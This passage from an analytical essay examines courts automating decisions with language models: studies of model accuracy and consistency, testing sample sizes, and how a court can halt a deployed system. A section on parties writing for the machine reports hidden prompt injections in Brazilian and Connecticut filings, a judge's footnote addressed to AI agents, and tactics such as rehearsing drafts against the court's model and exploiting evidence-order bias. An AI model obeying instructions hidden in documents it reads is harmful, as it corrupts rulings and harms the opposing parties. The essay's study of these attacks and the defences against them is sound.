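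Unlike these agencies, a court that automated its default judgments would not be collecting the money itself, and it would publish at least some of its rulings. Those advantages shrink if the court accepts one side's data without checking it and treats the other side's silence as agreement, as both agencies did.

### Whether any system is already final

No court is known to run a system whose decisions are beyond human review from the moment it issues them. But a stage 4 decision can become final simply because a deadline passes. In Germany, the enforcement order becomes binding when the second two-week period ends, with rare exceptions, such as when the debtor missed the deadline through no fault of their own. After that, nobody will check whether the creditor was right. Since Stuttgart alone has issued more than 20 million enforcement orders, this has probably happened millions of times.

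The distinction between the last two stages is therefore less firm in practice. A debtor who opens the envelope on time has a right to a judge, but one who misses the deadline because of a month in hospital may first have to persuade the court to excuse the delay.

Private arbitration comes closest to a system that is final by design. In the American Arbitration Association's AI Arbitrator, a human still reviews and issues each award, but other developers want to remove that person. *We Built Judge.AI. And You Should Buy It* (Gandall, Kieffaber and McLaren, 2025) presents Arbitrus, an arbitration service that replaces the arbitrator with AI. The paper is partly a sales pitch, so it is weak evidence of how well the system decides real disputes.

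Arbitration law, more than the software, would make an automated award final. Under the US Federal Arbitration Act, a court can set aside an award for reasons such as fraud, evident bias, a refusal to hear important evidence, or a decision that went beyond the arbitrator's powers, but not for an ordinary mistake about the facts or the law. In *Hall Street Associates v. Mattel* (2008), the US Supreme Court held that the parties cannot widen these grounds by contract. But they can agree to an appeal before a human arbitrator, which would bring an automated award back to stage 4.

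Suppose the credit card agreement in the hypothetical $3,000 claim had sent all disputes to an automated arbitrator with no such appeal. The defendant doesn't respond, the system misses page 41, and it awards the debt buyer the full amount. The buyer then asks a court to confirm the award, because it needs a judgment before it can take part of the defendant's wages. A judge would sign that judgment, but the age of the debt alone would not be a reason to refuse. The defendant could argue that they never agreed to arbitration, or that a computer program cannot be an arbitrator, but they would have to respond first.

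## What must be shown before a machine may decide

If a defendant's case ends in an automated award with no appeal, the defendant's only protection is the evidence gathered about the system before it was switched on. A court needs more of this evidence, or assurance, at each successive stage, and more of it must concern the system alone.

### What to test at each stage

At the preparation stage, a tester mainly needs to know whether the cited sources exist and support the sentences that cite them. *Judge Dread?* (Suttle, 2026) cites a database of 1,598 cases involving invented sources, typically in papers that lawyers or litigants had drafted with AI. Looking up each citation exposes invented sources, but finding omissions takes independent research.

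At the recommendation stage, the test has to compare people working with the tool to people working without it. Testing the tool's accuracy is not enough, because people may ignore good advice and accept bad advice. The trials in Dane County and with the Los Angeles law students made this comparison. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi liken such studies to Phase 3 drug trials, which measure a drug's effect on patients' health.

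From the sign-off stage onwards, a court also needs to know how often the system is wrong when no one corrects it. That error rate matters more when the reviewer is less attentive, and at the final stage it is the only figure that matters.

There is still little evidence on how well language models decide whole disputes alone. The best-known evidence comes from two experiments by Eric Posner, a law professor at the University of Chicago, and Shivam Saran, an independent researcher. In each experiment, they gave a model the same materials that other researchers had given to federal judges.

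### GPT-4o and 31 judges in a war crimes appeal

Posner and Saran (2026), in *Judge AI*, used a case that the legal scholars Spamann and Klöhn had adapted from the Yugoslav war crimes tribunal. In the case, a trial court has convicted a military commander who supplied an allied army that committed atrocities. His appeal depends on whether the prosecution had to prove that he directed his help specifically at the crimes.

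Spamann and Klöhn varied the earlier ruling that the 31 judges received and the character of the defendant. Some judges received a ruling that this proof was unnecessary, which supported the conviction, and the others received a ruling that it was required. The defendant was either a remorseful man who later worked for reconciliation or an unrepentant one who ridiculed the tribunal. His character was not supposed to matter legally.

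Posner and Saran ran each of the four versions 25 times with GPT-4o, for a total of 100 decisions. The trial judgments averaged about 229,000 tokens, but GPT-4o could take in only 128,000, so it worked from its own summaries of the judgment and the earlier ruling.

The judges favoured the remorseful defendant and showed no significant tendency to follow precedent, while GPT-4o followed precedent and showed no significant response to the defendant's character. They differed most when the defendant was remorseful and precedent supported his conviction. In those cases, GPT-4o always upheld the conviction, and the judges upheld it 40 percent of the time.

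Posner and Saran conclude that GPT-4o applies precedent correctly, which seems generous. The model upheld the conviction in 98 percent of runs when precedent supported it, and still did so in about 76 percent when precedent favoured the defendant. Decisions against precedent weren't necessarily wrong, because the precedent was persuasive and not binding, but the researchers suspect a bias towards upholding the lower court.

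GPT-4o never gave reasons that pointed to the opposite outcome from the one it chose, but three of the 31 judges did, perhaps because they had only an hour.

The researchers also tested six other models, and most of them followed precedent too. Llama 4 Scout also responded to sympathy. GPT-4.1's decisions varied with temperature, a setting that controls how random the output is. It tended to decide against precedent at 0.7 and follow it at 1.0.

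### GPT-5 and 61 judges in a car accident case

The second experiment, reported in *Silicon Formalism* (Posner and Saran, 2026), uses a more ordinary dispute. Two friends who live in the same state have a car accident in another. The passenger's pain, scarring and other non-financial losses come to $750,000. In the experiment, Kansas law caps such damages at $250,000 and Nebraska law doesn't, so the judge must decide which state's law applies.

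Which state's law applies depends on where the court sits. A Wyoming court follows a fixed rule and applies the law of the state where the accident happened. A South Dakota court applies the law of the state with the "most significant relationship" to the case. Klerman and Spamann, who designed the original study, took this to mean the state where both people lived. They also varied which of the two people was more sympathetic, which made eight versions. Posner and Saran ran each version 25 times with GPT-5, for 200 decisions.

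| Decider | Legally correct decisions |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 100% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 92% |
| GPT-4o | 90% |
| o4-mini | 79% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 75% |
| 61 federal judges | 52% |
| GPT-4.1 | 50% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 50% |

"Correct" here means the answer that Klerman and Spamann built into their design. Posner and Saran doubt that South Dakota's standard has only one right answer. The standard lists several connections for a court to weigh, and a judge who gives the place of the injury more weight than the parties' shared home may be using discretion that the law allows.

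This affects most of the judges' supposed errors. By the published counts, judges gave the expected answer in 10 of 13 Wyoming cases but only 22 of 48 South Dakota cases. In the Wyoming cases, where the rule is clear, the AI therefore scored 100 percent and the judges 77 percent, and the judges' figure comes from 13 people. Some of the South Dakota answers were plain mistakes, though. Seventeen judges chose Nebraska law although both parties had lived in Kansas, and nine of them relied on where the parties lived after the accident rather than at the time of it, as the test requires.

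The researchers tried to rule out memorisation. GPT-5 could not identify the study its materials came from, and several times confidently credited them to Cass Sunstein, a well-known law professor who had nothing to do with it. It also gave the same answers when they told it it was part of an experiment.

The result is good evidence that a strong model can apply a stated legal test to stated facts, and models newer than GPT-5 can presumably do it too. Legal theorists disagree about whether a judge should always do no more than apply the test to the facts.

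### What a tidy case leaves out

In both experiments, others had already done the work that takes up much of a trial judge's time. The war crimes file included a statement of agreed facts. In the accident case, an earlier judge had found the facts and set the damages. Both sides had submitted written arguments, and the accident file contained the full text of every source they cited. Neither case involved conflicting witnesses or missing documents.

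A default judgment is difficult for almost the opposite reason. The law on late claims is simple, but the facts are hard to establish because only one side has submitted anything. The decisive account statement may be on page 41, on a blurred scan, or in the files of a lender that never passed it on. A system could answer every choice-of-law question correctly and still wrongly approve the hypothetical $3,000 claim.

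A contested trial also has witnesses whose accounts conflict. The judge has to decide whom to believe and may ask questions that neither lawyer thought of. Neither experiment tests this, so a court can't use them to justify letting a model decide cases with live witnesses.

A useful test for default judgments would take complete files from the court's own queue, including bad scans. The files should be newer than the model's training data, so that the model cannot have seen them or the orders that followed.

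### Whether the same file gets the same answer

Grimmelmann, Sobel and Stein (2026), in *Generative Misinterpretation*, argue that language models are not yet fit for use in judges' chambers. Their first concern is whether the results are consistent and reproducible. Early evidence suggested they were not. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2025), in *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions*, took 500 federal appeals that judges had decided two to one. They gave each model a summary of the facts and both sides' arguments, and asked who should win. They asked each question 20 times in identical form, with the temperature set to zero to remove as much randomness as possible.

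Across repeated runs, Claude 3.5 gave contradictory answers to 10.6 percent of the questions, GPT-4o to 43 percent and Gemini 1.5 to 50.4 percent. OpenAI's o1, an early reasoning model, did so for 14 of 50 questions. A legal expert who compared contradictory answers found no unsound analysis in them. The models gave the arguments different weight from one run to the next, as two appeal judges might. But a litigant can reasonably expect the result not to depend on which run the court used.

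Changes in wording cause a similar problem. The law professor Jonathan Choi rephrased each of five legal questions 2,000 times and got conflicting answers (recounted in Kieffaber, 2025, *LLMs Are Bad Judges. So Use a Classifier Instead*). How often the answers conflicted is less certain. *Generative Gap Filling* (2026) points out that, on one question, one of Choi's two measures of the models' confidence implies that the answer flips at least 28 percent of the time, while the other implies at most 3.5 percent.

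These results are out of date, as later models have replaced all of those tested. There seems to be no published rerun of either test on 2026 models, and the newer evidence is mixed. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro gave the same answer in all 25 runs of each version of the accident case, so strong models can be very stable when the law is fairly clear, but split appeals are much harder.

Recent studies still find that models are unstable when grading other models' output, a task that only loosely resembles judging. *JudgeSense* (2026) tested 25 models and found that rewording the instructions reduced agreement on all four of its tasks. *Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges* (2026) adds that a model's results can become more repeatable while becoming more sensitive to wording, so a court has to test both properties.

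A court could run each file several times and take the majority answer. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) found that it took an average of 11 runs for the majority to reliably match the verdict from 50 runs. Voting makes answers more repeatable but not necessarily more accurate. If a model gives the wrong answer in 70 percent of runs on a file, the majority of 11 runs will be wrong about 92 percent of the time.

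Kieffaber's article promotes Arbitrus, the automated arbitration service, and reports that it was perfectly consistent when its developers reworded their questions. Consistency is worth having, but it doesn't show that the decisions are correct, because a program that granted every request would also be perfectly consistent.

### How many cases a court must check

If a system is wrong in a share *p* of cases, the chance that it gets *n* independent cases all right is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Suppose a tester checks *n* cases and finds no errors. The tester can then be 95 percent confident that the error rate is below the value of *p* that would make such a clean result only 5 percent likely. Setting (1 − *p*)ⁿ equal to 0.05 gives, for small *p*,

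*p* ≈ 3 / *n*.

If a machine decides 300 cases without an error, its error rate is probably below 1 in 100. Showing that the rate is probably below 1 in 1,000 takes 3,000 cases without an error. A single error among the 3,000 weakens the bound to about 1 in 630, and the court would then need about 4,700 cases in total, with no further errors, to restore the bound of 1 in 1,000.

The test cases have to be independent. GPT-5's 200 correct decisions came from running each of eight versions of one dispute 25 times, so they don't show an error rate below 1.5 percent, as 200 independent cases would. Posner and Saran agree that repeated runs are more like asking one person again than like asking 200 people. Even if the eight versions counted as separate cases, a perfect score on them would be compatible with an error rate as high as 31 percent.

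Real cases don't solve this if there are too few of them. In *Can Doctrine Harness Silicon Law Clerks?*, Engel, Hermstrüwer and Kruse (2026) tested seven models on 13 European Court of Human Rights cases about freedom of assembly. They wanted to compare ways of supplying a model with legal doctrine, and a small set may be enough for that. But it is too small to test whether a model is fit to decide cases, because even a perfect score on 13 cases would not rule out an error rate of about 21 percent.

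How many cases a court needs also depends on who checks the output afterwards. Suppose the court will tolerate 1 wrong final decision in 1,000, or 30 a year in a queue of 30,000 requests. The next table uses the catch rates from earlier examples and assumes that reviewers never make a correct draft wrong.

| Remaining check | Errors it corrects | Highest tolerable error rate for the system | Clean cases needed |
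|---|---|---|---|
| Sign-off, attentive reviewer | 60% | 1 in 400 | 1,200 |
| Sign-off, inattentive reviewer | 10% | 1 in 900 | 2,700 |
| Objection by the defendant | 6% | 1 in 940 | 2,820 |
| None | 0% | 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 |

Most of the increase in sample size comes when the reviewer stops paying attention. Moving from there to objections or to no check at all adds little, because the court was already relying almost entirely on the system.

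A court could defend a looser standard than 1 error in 1,000. In the Los Angeles audit, 4 percent of the default judgments the court had granted should have been refused outright, so a system that was wrong 1 time in 100 might be an improvement. Showing that error rate would take only 300 cases without a mistake. The argument for a stricter standard is that people are less likely to notice a machine's mistakes once nobody reads the files, and that those mistakes can all affect the same kind of defendant.

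A system can also have a low overall error rate while making the errors that matter most. If 4 percent of requests deserve refusal, a system that approves everything is right 96 percent of the time. A random sample of 3,000 requests would contain about 120 that deserve refusal, and catching all 120 would show only that the system misses fewer than about 1 in 40. To show that it misses fewer than 1 in 100, the court would need 300 such requests, or a random sample of about 7,500.

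A large court could manage this work. If three auditors each spent 14 minutes on every case, as in Los Angeles, 3,000 cases would take 2,100 hours, a little more than one person's working year. During the test, the court could run the system alongside its staff without letting any of the output take effect.

### Who decides what the right answer is

A test needs an answer key, and the easiest one to obtain is the court's own decisions. Engel and colleagues used the European court's rulings. That makes sense for studying how well models predict a court, but it rewards a model for repeating the court's mistakes. The problem would be especially serious in Los Angeles. A system that approved every request in the auditors' random sample would get a perfect score on the grounds they checked, because the court had done the same.

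Blair-Stanek and Van Durme's split appeals have a different problem as a test, because in each case one of the three judges disagreed with the majority decision that is treated as correct. GPT-4o matched the majority 54 percent of the time, and it is hard to say how much higher a good judge would score.

Independent auditors are a better source, but they make mistakes too. If the Los Angeles auditors were equally accurate and erred independently, their 88 percent agreement on the payment date means that each was wrong about 6.4 percent of the time, and a majority of three would be wrong in about 1.2 percent of cases. Because that is 12 times the error rate the court wants to rule out, even a perfect system would seem to fail the test if it were checked against the majority's answers.

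The court can reduce this problem by sending every case where the system and the auditors disagree to an experienced judge, who reads the file without knowing which answer came from the machine. This review would still miss cases where the auditors and the system made the same mistake.

Using other models as auditors would be much cheaper, but it has risks. *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026) had three models and several human examiners grade essays from the Thai bar exam. On one answer the humans disagreed widely, giving 0, 3 and 4 points, while the models gave 4, 4 and 5.5. On some other answers, too, all three models gave higher marks than most of the humans.

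Careful human reading is also hard to replace because weak legal writing can look good. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025) tested models on the exam for Poland's public procurement appeal chamber. They were right on 72 percent of the facts but less than 40 percent of the legal reasoning. One examiner commented, "it looks legitimate until you read it carefully". Newer models would probably do better, but a hurried audit could still miss errors of this kind.

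### Why one model's errors are worse than many judges' errors

Suppose 100 reviewers decide 300 requests each and get 5 percent wrong. They make 1,500 errors, as many as one system with the same error rate would make on the same 30,000 requests. But some reviewers will miss a particular defect and others will catch it. This is unfair to the defendants whose reviewer missed it, but the conflicting results give lawyers and appeal courts a reason to investigate. If a single model misreads a certain kind of account statement, every defendant with that kind of statement may lose, and there are no conflicting results to draw attention to the error.

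GPT-4o's results in the accident case are a small example. All 21 of its wrong answers in 200 runs came from the 50 runs on South Dakota cases where both parties had lived in Kansas. It was wrong in 42 percent of those runs and none of the others, a pattern that its overall score of 90 percent doesn't show.

*When Do LLMs Apply the Wrong Law?* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) found a much larger pattern. China replaced several older statutes with a single Civil Code in 2021, but the older statutes still govern many disputes about earlier events. The study collected 51,956 civil judgments and tested nine models on samples of them, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Each model saw the facts and the claimant's demands, and had to name the provisions that applied. An answer counted as correct only if it named the right version of the right provision.

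All nine models scored above 70 percent when the new code applied and below 25 percent when the old law did. Citing the new code where the old law governed accounted for 69 to 94 percent of each model's errors. The models could mostly answer direct questions about the rules, scoring at least 88 percent on which statute a provision came from and above 80 percent on when each law applies, but they didn't apply those rules to the cases.

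More reasoning didn't reliably help. Claude Opus 4.6 scored below 3 percent on cases governed by the old law at every level of reasoning effort tested. A general reminder to check when the events took place raised Gemini 3.1 Pro's score from about 14 percent to about 50, but Claude's only to 10–13 percent. The cases are Chinese and the scoring is strict, but the same error could easily occur elsewhere. If California changed its time limit for debts that arose after a certain date, a model that made this error would apply the new limit to older debts too.

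A second model from a different company can catch some of these errors if the court sends every disagreement to a person. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) gives some support for this, as it compared 15 models and found that most of their failures were specific to particular models. But a second model won't catch errors that both models make. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 agreed on 79 percent of Blair-Stanek and Van Durme's questions, although each matched the court only slightly more than half the time. If their errors had been unrelated, they would have agreed about 50 percent of the time. The summaries may have favored one side in some questions, or similar training may have led the models to similar views.

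Questions of reasonableness may be especially prone to this. *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (2026) put 25 such questions to people and to models. The models tracked human opinion fairly well, but on several questions their answers varied much less than people's. Most of the models answered 24 when asked how much notice a landlord should give.

Human judges share errors too, so the difference is one of degree. The Los Angeles court's habit of granting nearly every request is one example, and more than half of the 17 judges who wrongly chose Nebraska law had confused the dates in the same way. That difference still affects how a court should design its test. A random sample of 3,000 cases could easily miss a problem that affects 1 case in 5,000, so testers also need to look deliberately for unusual files, such as old debts, changed laws and documents in other languages.

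### Why an update reopens the test

Test results apply only to the model version the court tested. GPT-4.1 is newer than OpenAI's GPT-4o, but it scored 50 percent on the accident case, where GPT-4o scored 90. GPT-4.1 got every South Dakota case right and every Wyoming case wrong, apparently because it applied the law of the parties' shared home wherever the court sat. Newer models are usually better, and GPT-5 later scored 100 percent, but a court that had switched from GPT-4o to GPT-4.1 without retesting would have got a whole category of cases wrong.

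Academic research is too slow to do this testing for the courts. Posner and Saran first posted *Judge AI* in January 2025, and by the time a journal published it in 2026, GPT-4o, the model it tested, was several generations old.

The system's answers also depend on the model's instructions and settings. GPT-4.1 treated precedent differently when the researchers changed the temperature setting. When they told GPT-4o to assess the war crimes judgment as a legal scholar instead of deciding the appeal as a judge, the defendant's character began to affect its answers. A court should therefore treat a new instruction or setting as a new version of the system.

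The same goes for the collection of past cases that a system searches. *How Retrieved Past Cases Influence LLM Approval Decisions* (2026) tested models on whether to approve requests under written policies. Without past cases, GPT-6.1 Sol matched the human answer 94.9 percent of the time. It matched less often when given the facts of past cases without their outcomes. Oddly, seeing the facts of approved requests made the models less likely to approve the new one, perhaps because the comparison showed what it lacked. These weren't court cases, but a court that adds last year's rulings to its search library could shift its system's decisions without any change to the model.

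A system can be out of date when the law changes. In the Colombian study, only one of the 15 models correctly answered a question about a 2024 ruling on job protection. The researchers attributed the other models' failures to case law that came after their training.

Retesting can take less work than the first test. The court can run the new version on the 3,000 files it has already audited and have people read only those where the answer changed. If 40 answers changed, three auditors each spending 14 minutes on each file would need 28 hours in total. The court should add some fresh files each time, because a developer might have trained the new version on the old ones and the old set won't contain problems that have appeared since.

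All of this requires the court to know when the system has changed, because evidence about one version may not apply to the next. Many courts will rent a model that runs on the provider's computers, and Blair-Stanek and Van Durme warn that such models are developed out of public view. A contract would have to fix the version and give the court enough notice to test the next one.

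## Parties who write for the machine

A contract can fix the version of a court's model, but parties can still change what they send it. The audited files used to test the model come from parties who expected a human reader. Once parties know that a machine reads first, or decides alone, they have a reason to write for it, and the model's error rate may then differ from the one measured in the test.

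A party might put text in a filing that only the model will read, or test drafts on the same model before filing. It might also exploit features that should not affect the result, such as the order of the evidence. Hidden text is plainly misconduct, but testing drafts and exploiting such features are hard to tell apart from good advocacy.

### Hidden instructions in filings

Security researchers call planted instructions *prompt injection*. It can work because a language model receives its operator's instructions and the documents it reads as one stream of text. A digital filing can also contain words that a person cannot see, such as white letters on a white page. In *Are We Reading the Same Brief?*, the Louisiana judge Scott Schlegel asked whether court systems sometimes "ingest one document while the judge reads another". Techdirt's *Pro Se Plaintiff Caught Hiding Prompt Injections In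 Court Filings* quotes his warning that a tool may not distinguish a court's standing order from "directions buried in a filing".

Most of the known cases of hidden text in court filings come from Brazil, and *A tentativa 'invisível' de manipular a Justiça com IA que preocupa tribunais* (Tavares, 2026) describes several. The first known American case came in late July 2026, in Connecticut. According to Ifrah Law's *In the Age of AI Litigators Must Read Between the Lines*, the text was hidden in a motion for default, the kind of request that makes up the queue in Los Angeles. *Person Hides Prompt Injection in Legal Filing* (Koebler, 2026) reports that the plaintiff, who was representing himself, said he was auditing the court's systems.

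| Place | What the writer wanted from the AI | Who found the text | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| São Paulo | Free legal aid and urgent relief for the claimant | The court, using its own AI tools | The judge demanded an explanation |
| Pará | A superficial reply to the claim | The court | Fine of R$84,200 (about $16,000) |
| Minas Gerais | Summaries that favoured the claimant over a bank | The bank's lawyers | Fine of R$8,100 |
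| Connecticut | Output that agreed with the filing | A person at the court who noticed odd blank space | Loss of electronic filing rights |

None of these reports shows that hidden text changed a ruling. In Connecticut it could not have, because the court does not use AI to process filings. In Pará, the court's AI flagged the text, according to Tom's Hardware's *Brazilian lawyers busted for attempting to manipulate court's AI with prompt injection*. That text seems to have been aimed at AI that the opposing lawyers might use to draft their reply. The two lawyers who wrote it said they wanted to protect their client from AI. The employer never responded, and the judge partly upheld the claim by default, according to OAB-MT, a state branch of Brazil's bar association.

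The known cases of planted instructions are the ones that failed. The São Paulo filing dates from 2025, but the court found its hidden paragraph only in May 2026. That month Brazil's Superior Tribunal de Justiça (STJ), a national appeal court, opened an inquiry into its own filings. By August the STJ was using its AI computers to look for planted instructions, according to its *Ata da Reunião da Comissão de Tecnologia* (2026). By November it had found them in at least 40 filings, according to *STJ encontra comandos ocultos em pelo menos 40 peças processuais* (Bonin, 2026). There is no good estimate of how common planted instructions are in courts generally. Job applicants have a similar incentive, and a study of 196,682 résumés found planted instructions in roughly 1 percent, according to Search Engine Journal.

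In September, Brazil's Supreme Court had its first case of a lawyer planting text aimed at AI. The lawyer admitted planting it and blamed "anguish", and Justice Cristiano Zanin denied using AI for his votes (Macia, 2026, *Zanin e Moraes votam para multar advogado em primeiro caso*). *Moraes multa em R$ 5 mil advogado que tentou burlar sistema* (Pontes, 2026) reports a fine of R$5,000, or less than $1,000.

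### A judge's note to AI agents

On November 30, 2026, Nancy Rosenstengel, a federal judge in Illinois, openly wrote to AI systems. At a hearing in an employment case against US Steel, a lawyer had typed her questions into his phone and read out the answers, sometimes after pauses of 20 to 30 seconds. Davis (2026), in *Federal judge says no to lawyers using chatbots in courtroom*, reports that she barred lawyers from using AI while arguing before her but did not sanction him. The lawyer says he used AI responsibly.

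On the last page of her 34-page order, a US judge addressed a footnote to "any AI agent reading this order". Radar Digital's *US judge bans AI in hearings and warns chatbots* reports that the footnote concerns users who ask for legal analysis during a hearing or trial. She asks AI systems to warn these users that courts generally frown on this, and to refer them to the local rules, the rules of professional conduct and the judge.

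The law professor Eugene Volokh, who drew attention to the footnote in Reason on December 2, thought it unclear whether it would affect any AI program. He seems right, because a chatbot can act on the footnote only if it has encountered the order, and a lawyer in another courtroom has little reason to supply it. The footnote is good evidence that a judge now writes for software as well as people, but not that software follows her instructions. It has nothing to do with AI deciding cases.

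However, a tool that reliably ignored instructions in the documents it reads would ignore Rosenstengel's footnote as well as a litigant's hidden text. To follow the footnote but not the hidden text, it would have to identify which documents come from a court, and a litigant could try to fake a document's origin too.

### Order, prestige and other irrelevant features

A filing can also sway a model without containing any instruction. In *Legal Decision Biases in GPT*, Bessis, Wills and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-4o and GPT-5.2 simplified criminal cases that other researchers had already tested on people. They changed the order of the incriminating and exonerating evidence, and in some versions asked for a provisional view of guilt before the final one. Neither change should matter, but GPT-4o's judgments shifted strongly with the order of the evidence. Asking for a provisional view also affected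 them, though in a different pattern from the one seen in people. GPT-5.2 showed similar but weaker effects.

*Assessing Cognitive Biases in LLMs for Judicial Decision Support* (Liu, 2026) tested five models on pairs of cases that differed in one detail, usually with ten runs per version.

| Detail changed | Effect on people | Effect on the models |
|---|---|---|
| The employer accused of discrimination is a prestigious firm | Damages 3 times as high | 1.6 to 3 times as high |
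| The accused embezzler is a doctor, not a receptionist | Sentence 8 months longer | From 3 months shorter to about a year longer |
| The expert witness is from Ohio State, not Yale | Death sentence 1.5 points likelier on a ten-point scale | 0.1 to 0.6 points likelier |

The models mostly did a little better than people. But this is a small study by a high-school student, and the human figures come from separate research, some of it on jurors. The averages are also shaky, since Gemini 2.5 Flash's awards ranged from $20 million to $325 million. Claude Sonnet 4 gave usable answers only for the first pair.

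There is less evidence on length and tone. Liu cites research in which models that graded text outside the courts showed biases related to length, authority and sentiment. It's reasonable to suspect that a long, confident pleading would benefit from similar biases, but neither experiment tested this.

Human judges have many biases too. Liu cites a study in which Israeli parole boards ruled favourably about 65 percent of the time just after a food break and almost never just before the next one, though critics have argued that prisoners without lawyers tended to be heard last. Another study linked a 10°F rise in temperature to 6.55 percent fewer favourable decisions. Posner and Saran's war crimes experiment showed that judges can also be more responsive than a model to a sympathetic defendant.

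On these figures, a model may well be less biased than a judge. It can still be easier to exploit, because a party chooses the order of its evidence and which expert to hire, but not the weather or when the judge eats. If one model decides every case, a tactic that works in one is likely to work in others.

### Trying out a claim before filing it

Lawyers have long rehearsed arguments in front of colleagues or mock juries, but never in front of the judge who will decide. If a court rents a publicly available model, a party can rent the same one and have it decide the case any number of times. There seems to be no published study of how much this helps, but a simple calculation gives a rough estimate.

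Suppose a claim is weak, and the system would accept only 5 percent of the ways a party might word it. A party that files its first draft has a 5 percent chance of success. If it tests 50 drafts first, and each has an independent 5 percent chance, the probability that at least one succeeds is

1 − 0.95⁵⁰ ≈ 92 percent.

The party then files that draft. The true figure would be lower because drafts of the same claim resemble each other.

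Rehearsing a draft on a copy of the court's system helps a party only if the court's system gives the winning draft the same answer. If the model's answers vary randomly between runs, a draft that won in rehearsal may lose in court. Taking the majority of 11 runs makes a system more consistent, which also makes it easier to rehearse against. A court can hide its instructions, settings and search library so that a party's copy behaves a little differently, but some drafts that won in rehearsal would probably still win in court.

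### What the human reader adds at each stage

Suppose the debt buyer in the hypothetical $3,000 claim had hidden an instruction in the complaint for any AI to treat the payment date as proven. At the preparation stage, the system's memo might then leave out the account statement on page 41. A judge who reads the file cannot see the instruction, so it does not affect that reading. The judge can compare the dates and refuse the claim without discovering the instruction.

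At the recommendation stage, the judge first sees that the system has marked the date requirement as met, and the file helps only if the judge opens it. At sign-off, nothing requires the person approving the order to work out the answer. A manipulated draft may also be harder to catch than an ordinary mistake, because the system will usually give plausible reasons for it.

When a decision is open to objection, the manipulated order binds the defendant as soon as the system issues it. The defendant would have to object, but a paper copy of the complaint would look normal. If the decision is final, the defendant cannot object at all. A US court can set aside an arbitration award that a party obtained by fraud, but somebody would have to find the hidden text first. A party that only arranged its evidence in a favourable order has not committed fraud.

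### Defences and their limits

The most direct defence against hidden text is to have the system read an image of each page, so that it receives only what a judge would see. A court can also compare the image with the digital text and flag any differences. A person has to check these flags, because some will be false alarms caused by the invisible text layer that makes many scanned files searchable. *PhantomLint* (2025) presents a tool for detecting hidden prompts in documents.

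The court can also label filings as evidence and tell the model to follow no instructions inside them. This should help, but the label is only more text, and a model may not always respect it. Labeling also doesn't address biases from order or prestige, because these don't depend on an instruction that the model could ignore. Bessis and colleagues tried to remove the biases they found by rewording their prompts, with limited and inconsistent results.

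Standard forms further restrict what parties can write. A creditor who uses Germany's automated payment procedure picks a claim type from a catalogue and enters an amount, which leaves little room for persuasion. But a form also has no place for unusual facts.

Running a second model makes rehearsal harder. If each model independently accepted 5 percent of drafts, only 0.25 percent would pass both, and a party testing 50 drafts would have about a 12 percent chance of finding one that passed, compared with 92 percent against a single model. But models tend to share errors, so the real benefit would be smaller. Hidden text addressed to any AI may also work on both.

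A court can run the same model on altered versions of a file, with the evidence in reverse order or the name of a prestigious firm removed, and send the case to a person if the answer changes. *LLMs on Trial* (2025) studies fairness this way, changing one attribute, such as the level of the court, while keeping the legal facts the same. The method detects only the influences that someone thought to test.

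Another defence is to have people read a random sample of files without seeing the system's answer. If staff read 300 of 30,000 requests and 30 of the 30,000 contain planted text, the sample has about a 26 percent chance of including at least one of those 30. Sampling works much better against large-scale abuse. If a debt buyer had planted the text in 3,000 requests, the sample would contain about 30 of them. Staff would still need software that reveals hidden text, since the reader in Connecticut noticed the text only because it left a gap on the page.

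In June 2026 Brazil's National Council of Justice (CNJ), which oversees the country's courts, issued *Nota Técnica n. 2635739* (2026), which recommends measures to prevent, detect and audit such attacks. The intelligence centre of the Minas Gerais courts (CIJMG, 2026) calls the judge's own conduct when using AI the most effective barrier. That is sensible advice where judges still decide cases, but at stage 4 there is no judge to follow it.

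Penalties deter people only if they expect to be caught. The fine in Pará was about a tenth of the amount claimed. If courts caught 1 attempt in 100 and imposed fines of that size, the average fine per attempt would be one-thousandth of the claim. Lawyers can also lose their licences, which probably worries them more. Hidden text stays in the file, so a court can search old cases for it, as São Paulo's discovery suggests.

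### Who gains from better tools

Richer parties already hire better lawyers, and AI could narrow that gap. Judge Walter Spader wrote in his decision punishing the Connecticut plaintiff that honest use of AI lets a person who cannot afford a lawyer "put a readable document before the court". If a chatbot helped more defendants in Los Angeles answer the claims against them, the court would at least hear from both sides in those cases.

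Large claimants also benefit from practice, an advantage that is harder to share. A debt buyer with 3,000 similar claims a year could use one standard wording in half of them and another in the rest. If the court approved 95 percent of the first group and 97 percent of the second, chance alone would produce a gap that large less than 1 percent of the time, and the company would have good reason to use the second wording in every claim. It could do this without access to the model and without breaking any obvious rule. A defendant who is in court once has no such results to learn from.

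People working alone may also draw the wrong conclusions from a chatbot's answers. Security Affairs' *Invisible AI Prompts Trigger Court Sanctions* suggests that the Connecticut plaintiff may have prompted an AI until it agreed with him and then taken its agreement as proof that he was right. This is a guess about one man, but a plausible one. A company, unlike someone working alone, can compare the model's answers with thousands of real outcomes.

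A court could let everyone test claims on its system. This would help occasional litigants and let outsiders look for errors, but it would also make it easy to rehearse claims. Keeping the system closed has the opposite effects, and it hinders large claimants least because they can learn from their results. For a court full of repeat claimants, open testing seems better, as long as people still read some of the files. Open testing would do little for a defendant who never responds, since the debt buyer would still be the only party submitting anything to the system.

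## Stopping a court system that is already deciding cases

Suppose a court discovers that a debt buyer has planted text in its filings to manipulate the court's AI system, or that last month's update makes the system misread scanned dates. Someone has to stop the system, take over the cases it was about to decide and find the ones it got wrong. How hard that is depends mostly on how much the system does without a judge.

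| Stage | How to halt the system | Work left afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Preparation | The judge closes the tool | Recheck memos and drafts in open files |
| 2. Recommendation | The court hides the recommendations | Look again at decisions that relied on them |
| 3. Sign-off | The court blocks new drafts | Give the queue to people and re-examine signed orders |
| 4. Decision open to objection | The court blocks new orders and suspends enforcement of recent ones | Extend objection deadlines, give pending cases to people, reopen wrong decisions |
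| 5. Final decision | The court blocks new orders | Give pending cases to people; wrong decisions stand |

A judge who distrusts a research tool can stop using it immediately, without anyone's permission, and continue with the same cases. But memos the tool has already written remain in the case files, so the judge also needs to know which memos came from it.

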